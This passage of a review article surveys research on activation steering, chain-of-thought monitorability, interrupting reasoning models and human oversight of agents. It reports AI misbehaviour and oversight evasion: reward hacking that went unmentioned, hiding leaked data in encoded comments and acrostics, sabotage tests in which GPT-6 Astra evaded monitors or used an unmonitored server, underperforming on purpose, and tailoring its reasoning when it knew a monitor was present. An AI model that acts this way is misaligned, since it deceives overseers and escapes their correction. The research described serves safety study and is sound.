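In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found that steering didn't correct a single wrong answer in any of the seven models they tested. They gave 500 trivia questions to the models, which had 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict wrong answers. They then added or subtracted the direction that separated wrong from right answers, at one layer and at the position just before the first token of the answer. They tried six settings, up to three standard deviations either way. Choosing a different layer made no difference.

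Correcting a trivia answer with a single direction is harder than correcting the medical cases, where the model only had to change its assessment from harmless to hazardous. A trivia answer has to name the right person or place, and a direction that represents "this answer is wrong" doesn't contain that name. If a model never learned who won a particular race, steering it away from error can't supply the winner. The smallest model answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so missing knowledge could explain many of the failures.

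A result of exactly zero is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues still found no corrections when they repeated the test with random sampling instead of always taking the most likely token, even though sampling alone would normally correct a few wrong answers. They also don't report how often steering changed an answer or how many right answers it made wrong. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the intervention was too weak, it damaged the text, or something was wrong with the software.

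The probes did detect some errors before the first token of the answer, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66 in the four models with more than a billion parameters. In two of those models, the signal was significantly stronger before the answer than four tokens into it, but only one difference remains significant after correction for the number of models tested.

Roy and colleagues see this early signal as the probes' main advantage, because the model's confidence in its finished answer predicted errors better. In Qwen2.5-7B, confidence had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the best probe. But the model computes its probabilities for the first token before the software draws it, so some measure of confidence is available just as early. The researchers didn't compare the probes with that measure. Trivia answers also have little need for an early warning, since they are only a few words long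 and a service can check the model's confidence in the finished answer before showing it. Early signals would be more useful for long answers, which this experiment didn't test.

### Models that return to the question

Sometimes a model returns to its original task while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards unrelated topics at every token. When steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A separate model graded the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to optics.

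Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of answers. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. These counts include only explicit restarts, so they miss cases where a model drifted back to the question without saying so.

Off-topic text alone can cause such a restart, so a restart doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected the interference with its hidden states. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the opening of a steered answer to an unsteered copy of the model, the copy restarted in 7–13.5% of cases. The steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases in the matching test. The unsteered copy's new attempts succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% for the steered model.

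McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the model needs more than relevant preceding text to stay on topic after a restart. Under steering, continuations with no earlier text scored 8.7 on a relevance scale. Continuations that followed a relevant passage as long as the model's corrected attempt scored 30.4, and the model's own corrected text scored 54.5. They conclude that recent relevant text accounts for only about half of the recovery. That share is probably an underestimate, because they used only episodes in which the model's new attempt had improved but didn't select the other continuations for success.

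A model might treat a helpful change as a mistake and undo it, which is a risk for anyone trying to redirect a run. An instruction can make this more likely. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of steered answers. They haven't tested whether models also recover from steering intended to make them safer or more honest. The 3.8% recovery rate is much too low to explain why steering left three quarters of the missed medical hazards uncorrected, particularly since the medical experiment used a much smaller model.

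### Why an accurate reading may not help

Part of the explanation may be that the directions that best predict the right answer aren't the ones that determine the model's answer. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly 59% of the time and the first probe 80%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the first probe was no better than the model.

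Each probe uses one direction per answer option. On the three sets of questions with the largest gaps, the two groups of directions were 60–80° apart in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in later ones. Moving a state along one direction doesn't change the reading along a perpendicular one, so steering towards "correct" could leave the signal for the model's chosen option almost unchanged.

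Park and colleagues' method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state until the second probe's scores match those of the first. If *K* and *P* are the matrices that turn a hidden state into the two sets of scores, and the constant terms are left out, the smallest change that does this is

**h**′ = **h** + *P*⁺(*K***h** − *P***h**)

where *P*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *P*, which converts a desired change in scores into the smallest matching change in the state. If the first probe favours option B and the second favours option A, the change pushes the state towards the pattern that normally comes before the model chooses B. Unlike a fixed steering vector, it is different for every question.

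Park and colleagues report that KAPPA narrows the gap across several models and benchmarks, raises accuracy more than earlier steering methods do, and carries over to free-form answers. This is evidence that steering can close at least part of the gap. But on a multiple-choice question, software could skip the steering and give the first probe's answer. KAPPA would be more useful for free-form answers, where there is no list of options.

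The probe may be more accurate than the model partly because it learned how often "undetermined" is the correct option, so the higher accuracy doesn't prove that the model had the right answer and failed to give it. In some of the tests, that option is correct for about half the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose it in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe, trained on labelled questions of the same kind, chose it in 38–51%.

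A readable state can also appear to have no effect on the output because of when it is tested. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma4-12B on addition and subtraction problems with answers below 100, which the model writes one digit at a time. Just before the first digit, they found 22 directions in the hidden state that together controlled the answer. When they replaced the state's values along these directions with those from a different problem, the model gave that problem's answer in 69–86% of cases.

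Thirteen of the 22 directions do not directly affect the digits' scores. Using only those 13, the researchers could pick the right number from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, but changing them alone produced the other sum's full answer in only 3.2–6.4% of cases. These directions looked like a clear case of information that is present but unused.

The 13 directions that don't affect the current digit affect the next one. Juan and colleagues took these 13 from a sum whose answer was 57 and the nine that affect the current digit from a sum whose answer was 52. The model still wrote 5 first. In tests of this kind, its top choice for the second digit matched the answer to the sum that supplied the 13 directions in 77.6% of cases. Attention had carried the information forward through the key-value cache. The researchers found the same pattern in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

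An experimenter who checked only the first digit would have concluded that the 13 directions had almost no effect. But a one-token delay can't explain the results on trivia questions, because Roy and colleagues scored complete answers.

A third possibility is that most of what a probe reads has little influence on the output. Gurnee and colleagues obtained a direction for the unspoken middle step in each of 90 questions by averaging hidden states, much as Basu and colleagues did for hazards. They split each direction into a part composed of Jacobian-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped it from affecting the lens vectors in later layers. A direction obtained by averaging may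 therefore contain much that helps with detection but hardly any of what is needed for correction.

Basu and colleagues suggest instead that later layers compensate for a change made at a single layer. Self-repair of this kind does occur in language models, but they didn't measure it, and their evidence is that the sparse autoencoder had no effect. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether the change shrinks as it passes through later layers. They could also steer at several layers at once, which Basu and colleagues propose as a next step.

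Each of these explanations could be true in some cases, but no experiment has yet tested them against one another on the same errors. A useful test would start with questions the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so that missing knowledge couldn't explain the errors. It would then compare several kinds of steering against steering in a random direction, adding an instruction, and rerunning the model. Rerunning the model is an important comparison because it is easy and requires no access to hidden states.

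## Experiments that read, cut short or edit written reasoning

Written reasoning is the only intermediate state people can follow without special tools, as long as the developer lets them see it. Changing it is also simple in principle, since someone with access can add or delete a sentence and let the model continue. But reading it is useful only if it contains whatever affects the model's answer, and an edit helps only if the model responds to it sensibly.

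### Does the text show what drives the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Monitorability requires only that a monitor can use the text to work out a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. If a model misdescribes its arithmetic but writes that it is going to copy the answer key, its reasoning is unfaithful about the arithmetic but still lets a monitor catch the cheating.

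A common test is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model recommends treatment C in 20 of 100 answers to a medical question. Researchers then add a sentence saying that the patient favours C, and the model recommends it in 60 of 100 answers. The hint accounts for about 40 of those 60. If only 15 of the 60 mention the patient's opinion, then at least about 25 reached C because of the hint but give other reasons. Researchers can't tell which of the 45 answers that don't mention the opinion these are, because the model might have chosen C anyway in any one of them.

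This test covers only influences that researchers thought of planting, and it doesn't show whether the reasons in the text had any effect. To find that out, researchers can delete a sentence, have the model continue from that point many times, and compare the answers with those from continuations that kept the sentence. For a sentence *s* and an answer *A*,

effect of *s* = P(*A* | reasoning with *s*) − P(*A* | reasoning without *s*)

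If the model gives answer *A* in 80 of 100 continuations with the sentence and 50 of 100 without it, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points. A difference of up to about 14 points could easily be chance with 100 continuations of each kind, and this rises to about 44 points with ten of each. Testing every sentence of a long chain of reasoning therefore takes a lot of computation.

Deleting a sentence can leave a passage that the model would never have written. Resampling avoids this by having the model write replacements. Researchers then compare only the replacements that differ in meaning from the original. With either method, the model may write the missing thought a few sentences later, so the original sentence seems to have no effect even though the model needed the thought.

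A sentence can also have no effect because it describes a choice the model has already made. This may be true of the tool calls that probes could predict before the reasoning began. A monitor can still use such a sentence to detect a problem, but editing it would be a poor way to redirect the run.

When Anthropic investigates misconduct by models, its researchers treat reasoning transcripts cautiously because they may not reflect the model's actual reasoning. The researchers also check how the behaviour changes in similar runs or when they remove part of the situation.

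OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the hint test and two other kinds of test. In one, a monitor had to identify the steps the model took on tasks with very few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. In the other, the monitor had to predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheated on the checks it was supposed to pass. The monitor, another model called GPT-5.6 Sol, read the reasoning, the actions and outputs, or all of these.

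OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0. One that catches 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.72, but it would still flag a tenth of harmless runs, far too many to halt runs automatically.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and generally improved when the reasoning was longer. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms on a safety test. Its result may look exactly like an honest failure, and the reasoning may be the only text that shows the poor performance was deliberate.

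### Hard tasks need written steps

The best argument for relying on written reasoning is that models can't solve the hardest tasks without it. A standard model passes its vectors through the layers once per token, so it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it writes something. A longer chain of steps has to go through the text, because the token just written is the only result of the last layer that returns to the first. For example, probes couldn't forecast the small Qwen model's answer until the model had finished counting. The limit could be higher in a model that passed its vectors through the same layers several times between tokens.

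If a harmful plan takes many steps, the model has to write them down, and it could conceal them only by using some kind of code. OpenAI looked for signs that GPT-6 Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary text about something else, and found none.

OpenAI's sabotage tests fit this argument. The researchers gave Astra a coding task in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems and told it to carry out a second task, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected model weights, without the monitors noticing. They removed the secret instruction from the transcript before showing it to a monitor. Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading a monitor that saw only its reasoning, particularly when it had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage and when set to reason less. The instructions presumably left it with less to work out and so less to write.

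Astra almost never evaded a monitor built for these tests when the monitor could read everything. That monitor was designed to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so the result doesn't show that it could halt real runs. OpenAI also gives an example in which Astra got past a specialised monitor with full access. Astra sent a request to an unmonitored server and presented the change as a permitted test alongside its genuine work.

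The argument about hard tasks applies only when the harm itself takes a lot of reasoning. An agent can delete the wrong folder with a single command. The argument also covers fewer tasks as models improve, because a task that once needed a page of written steps may later need a line or none.

### Less informative reasoning

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that written reasoning is already becoming less useful to monitors.

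| What the monitor read | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Harder to monitor at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Easier to monitor |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row arose because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and short reasoning often left out the evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests.

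In two tests, one involving a patient's opinion and the other destructive actions, planted information changed how often Astra gave certain answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that information. In coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but a misleading description causes much the same trouble for a monitor whether or not it is deliberate.

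The gain in the second row is partly real, because in some tests Astra cited the planted hint more often in its final answers. But in another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments on a web page, while Sol used subtler hiding places such as acrostics and captions.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their written reasoning. Researchers paired benchmark questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain relevant words. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the fairest comparison uses passages of similar length. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

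In one case, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. This shows that fluent, readable reasoning can have nothing to do with the answer that follows. It isn't evidence that the model can hide complex reasoning, because the question needs recall rather than a series of steps.

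A model that disguises its reasoning when a user asks it to won't necessarily do so unprompted. However, OpenAI found some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring just because it had information that a monitor was present. In one test, that information alone made its reasoning disproportionately short.

Other developers' models also have considerable control over their written reasoning. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on the benchmark OpenAI used. That benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model, so developers could have had this problem for some time without measuring it.

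Another concern is how much models can do without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis of tasks with single-token answers, tries to estimate how long a task can take a person before Astra can no longer do it without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, whereas GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. Because the existing tasks were too easy to show where Astra would start to fail, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The resulting estimate is rough, but the scores on the real benchmarks are strong evidence that Astra no longer needs to write out its reasoning for many tasks.

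Lindsey cites the similar improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2 as a reason to improve and deploy monitors that read hidden states. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, also showed significant awareness that it was being tested or graded, and Anthropic found that the model didn't always put this awareness into words.

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to the model's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. The results in the table above come from tests that did not ask the model to evade monitoring, so OpenAI's description of the finding as based on tests that explicitly did is too narrow. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. An operator can therefore expect Astra to misbehave less, but its reasoning to reveal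 a smaller share of the misbehaviour that does occur.

OpenAI hasn't established why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It increased especially during reinforcement learning, alongside Astra's ability to solve tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that architecture changes did not cause the increase.

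### An accidental penalty on reasoning

The cause was much clearer in an accident at Google. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Researchers call this reward hacking, and developers try to penalise it. In one training run, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could also avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

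According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts the model took, the number it left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled. For every 100 shortcuts it took in a batch of tasks at the start, it would have mentioned about 89 and left out 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning about 80 and leaving out 46. Someone who tracked only the hacking terms would have concluded that training was fixing the problem while it was getting worse.

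In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. A monitor reading the reasoning would still have been useful, though it would have missed many more cases than at the start.

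Developers could make the same mistake less obviously by using a monitor's alarms as a training signal. The model might learn to avoid the behaviour, but it might also learn to avoid the words that set off the alarm. Keeping some monitors out of training doesn't remove all of this pressure, but it gives developers a way to notice whether the model has changed its behaviour or only its wording.

### Stopping the reasoning early

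An operator who spots a problem in the text in time still needs the model to respond properly to an interruption. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* on open-weight models, mainly Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small 1.2. The tasks ranged from school arithmetic to competition maths and programming problems that took gpt-oss more than six minutes on average.

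Each model first solved a problem without interruption. The researchers then cut off its reasoning at a point between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted text and had the model continue. Depending on the experiment, the inserted text was a request to hurry, new information about the problem or text that ended the reasoning.

For a hard stop, the researchers inserted the marker that normally closes a model's reasoning, which forced the model to answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning written before the stop. The hard stop is therefore also a crude deletion test, showing that the later reasoning often contributed to the answer. On some tasks, however, Magistral did slightly better after a late stop than when it finished its reasoning.

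On the harder problems, however, the models often continued reasoning in the answer after an early stop, which could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. They tried a stricter stop that also supplied the opening of the required answer format. In maths, this usually shortened the answers but reduced accuracy. In programming, it made little difference, because the models often continued reasoning in the program's comments.

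An operator therefore cannot reliably halt a run by closing the reasoning. Only the surrounding software can guarantee a halt, by ending the loop. A monitor that reads only the reasoning channel would also miss any steps that moved into the answer.

### Asking a model to hurry

A gentler interruption tells the model to answer faster but lets it continue reasoning. Qwen and gpt-oss generally wrote less after this instruction, while the length of Magistral's output changed little. On easy problems, accuracy stayed about the same. When the instruction came near the end, models sometimes wrote more than they would have otherwise, because they discussed the instruction instead of finishing.

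When interrupted during competition maths and programming problems, Qwen and gpt-oss sometimes abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and define it as closing the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining token allowance. Accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the interruption came 30% of the way through the reasoning, panic accounted for more than 90% of the new errors.

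Panic, in which a model gives up early after a request to hurry, can be uncommon. For Qwen3-8B on the competition problems, the panic rate at the 30% point was 3.8%. It rose to 13.1% when the researchers used a method that makes models reason in very short drafts, although concise reasoning is easier for people to read.

### Giving a model new information

The experiments that add new information come closest to redirecting a run. Wu and colleagues changed a detail of each problem, let the model start on the altered version, and then inserted an update that restored the original. In one programming task, the altered version allowed scores from 0 to *y*, and the update changed the range to 1 to *y*. This reduced the number of possible scores from *y* + 1 to *y*, so a model that ignored the update would probably get the wrong answer.

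GPT-5 wrote the alterations and the researchers checked them by hand. To test whether models had memorised the answers to the well-known original problems, the researchers also gave them the altered problems without the updates. The models almost never produced the original answers, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

Late updates were particularly damaging, reducing performance by up to 60%. In the programming example, a model noticed that the update contradicted the initial statement and went back and forth between the two. Models sometimes continued with the old version even though they had been instructed at the start to expect updates. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt, although the models mostly doubted the update. At the 30% point, self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors in these experiments. It was more common in maths than in programming, and gpt-oss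 showed very little of it.

A short passage added after the update eliminated the drop on the two easier maths collections. It was written as if the model had produced it, and included the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." A paraphrase worked about as well, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact wording. On competition maths and programming, the passage only reduced the drop, and Qwen3 remained especially fragile in programming.

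Correcting a run in progress can take much less computation than restarting it. If an update arrives after 90% of the reasoning, restarting would bring the total to about 190% of the original tokens. With guidance, gpt-oss never used more than 110% of the original tokens on programming problems, and its accuracy was about the same for early and late updates. For a less dependable model, restarting may be better because it removes the reasoning based on the old information.

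The success of the guidance also suggests a security risk. A model has good reason to distrust a message that appears in the middle of its work, because an attacker may have written it. The added sentence states that someone has verified the update but contains no proof, so anyone who could write into the reasoning could add the same sentence to a malicious instruction. The software would therefore have to check where an update comes from before inserting it.

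Wu and colleagues also tried sending the update as a new user message. With guidance, this worked slightly worse than inserting the update directly into the reasoning, but better than inserting an update without guidance. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B responded appropriately to updates, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was much less accurate than normal, even on school arithmetic.

These experiments tested corrections to the facts of a problem, with one useful update per run. A model taking a forbidden shortcut may respond differently when someone tells it to stop, particularly if the shortcut earned rewards during training. The experiments also didn't include agents, which may have changed files or sent messages before an update arrives.

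The researchers couldn't run the same test on closed models, because the developers' interfaces don't let outsiders interrupt the native reasoning and insert text into it. Instead, they had GPT-5.4 Mini write its reasoning in a labelled part of its answer, where they could interrupt it. They don't consider this equivalent, since reasoning written in an answer may not work like native reasoning. Only the developers can find out whether their current models leak reasoning, panic or distrust corrections in the same way.

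## Studies of people who watch a run and step in

In the interruption experiments, the researchers wrote the corrections in advance, so they always knew what was wrong and when to step in. Someone watching a real run has to notice the problem, work out what it is and decide whether to act, often while the model writes faster than a person can read. Most studies of people watching runs this way are small, and several measure how people felt about the process rather than which problems they caught.

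### Editing the reasoning before the answer appears

A long chain of thought is tedious to read, and a reader who wants to change it may not know where to start. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a prototype that displays the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, as a tree. A second model, GPT-4o, sorts the reasoning into topics and subtopics, which appear one after another as boxes on the screen. Users can edit, delete, regenerate or add boxes. GPT-4o also looks for places where the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as a travel budget, and Hippo pauses there so the user can supply it. When the user has finished, Hippo sends the edited reasoning back to the model, which uses it to write the answer.

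Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plainer version that showed the reasoning as continuous text, which they could also edit. In each version they asked for advice on a dilemma, either whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money or whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. They then rated the experience on nine scales from 1 to 7, including these six:

| Statement rated | Editable text | Hippo | *p*-value |
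|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I gained useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |

The ratings are all self-reports. People clearly felt more in control with Hippo, but nobody scored their answers, which would have been hard for dilemmas with no right answer. The gain in confidence could easily be due to chance, since the researchers tested nine ratings. Even if the gain is real, it is a benefit only if people also made better decisions.

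Participants rarely changed the tree unless Hippo asked them a question. With the continuous text, only four of the 16 typed in their own experiences or opinions. One participant said the reasoning "made a lot of sense", so there seemed to be nothing to change. Specific questions may therefore prompt more input than an edit button does, although another participant said that too many questions made the model seem less capable.

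*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) extends the idea to whole conversations but doesn't yet report a test with users. It describes a prototype workspace that stores each exchange together with whatever reasoning the provider returned. Users can navigate this record and trace a point in a graph of the reasoning back to the passage it came from. Letting them edit a passage so that the model continues differently is still only a proposal. Deleting a sentence from the screen may not remove it from what the model receives, because a later answer may repeat it or the provider's encrypted reasoning may still contain it. Conklin and North plan to compare the workspace with ordinary chat and with raw reasoning, and to count how often people accept incorrect advice in each, a count the Hippo study lacks.

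*From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram and lets the user fork it, so that the agent continues from an earlier step with new instructions. One participant saw three errors marked in red, opened each one and found that none had affected the rest of the run. Another used a fork to remind the agent to settle a web page's design before building it. These examples show how people can use the tool, but not whether it helps them do better.

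### Do readers catch mistakes?

People catch many errors in written reasoning when they know to look for them and can check each step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people each reviewed ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and participants had to judge whether it was correct and, if not, find the faulty step. The detection rate was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the steps. Participants were also slightly faster with the diagram, taking 58 seconds per solution instead of 65.

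However, 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted error, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often they would flag sound reasoning in a more typical mix of solutions. The solutions were also very short. At the plain-text group's pace, checking 500 steps would take more than an hour and a half.

In a larger experiment, readers often overlooked missing steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a model's moral judgement of a situation presented in a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The share who reported an error was 69.0% when the researchers had inserted a contradiction, 66.3% when they had inserted an invented detail, and only 39.4% when they had removed a necessary step. Since 15.5% also reported an error in sound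 reasoning, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing.

A confident tone made readers less likely to report an error. The researchers estimate that someone with a 50% chance of flagging a passage in a neutral tone would have about a 38% chance if the same passage used words like "clear" and "definitely". Readers' agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model hardly changed with the tone.

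Missed omissions matter most for oversight, because when a model takes a shortcut without mentioning it, its reasoning has this kind of gap. The readers in the experiment could compare the reasoning with the picture and the text, but someone checking whether a model has left out its real reason for an answer often has nothing to compare the reasoning with.

### When reasoning persuades

Reasoning may make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at spotting a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants received a bonus for each correct judgement, but few could have solved the problems themselves. About 25 people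 saw each kind of explanation. The researchers' accuracy figures imply the following acceptance rates:

| What participants saw with the problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

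Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but their figures don't support this. False trust was 47.3% when people saw only the answer and 41.9% when they also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning led people to accept more correct answers and about as many wrong ones, so it helped a little, but not with catching errors. Presenting arguments on both sides looks better, but each group judged fewer than 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six points could easily be chance.

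The summaries are what most users of commercial models would see, and they made hardly any difference in either column.

People may also give too little weight to something they know and the model doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which strongly affected the right decision. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

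In the second half, participants' final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The additional rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning and by 15.0 points with extensive reasoning. Some of that difference probably arises because reasoning had already improved accuracy slightly in the first half, when following the AI was usually wise. The harm to final decisions may therefore be small. Still, participants who knew exactly what the AI was missing deferred to it more often when they could read its reasoning.

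### Watching an agent at work

An agent's steps can look sensible even when its result is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, a description of each action and a live view of its browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 gave a wrong result. In one, a participant asked for garlic puffs and fries to be added to a pizza order. The agent's log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two in the cart.

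The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the three studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. All the groups were small, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the result is a reason not to judge an interface by how quickly or confidently people use it.

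In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that produced either correct code, code that failed a visible check, or code with a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, often while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. In earlier interviews, one user of coding agents admitted to looking closely at the agents' work only when something had gone wrong.

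Even attentive people can lose track of what an agent is doing. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants who were watching closely became unsure whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them. Seven also struggled to follow the web page and the agent's reasoning at the same time. The simplest way to avoid this is to review the finished work instead of watching. The 17 participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) could do this because they delegated such small tasks. Waiting until the end becomes riskier as tasks get longer and include irreversible actions.

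### Interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest published set of figures on how people supervise an agent outside the laboratory. It covers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026, when the agent asked for approval before each action by default. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

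Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each action beforehand and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate could have other causes. A new user who rejects a bad command at the approval prompt has no need to interrupt, so part of the increase may be the same oversight happening later. Experienced users may also take on longer or harder tasks, which give them more opportunities to interrupt.

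People interrupt agents for many reasons other than catching errors. Claude itself classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users already having enough help to continue alone. Other users wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people also sometimes take over from web agents before anything has gone wrong, to avoid a mistake they couldn't reverse.

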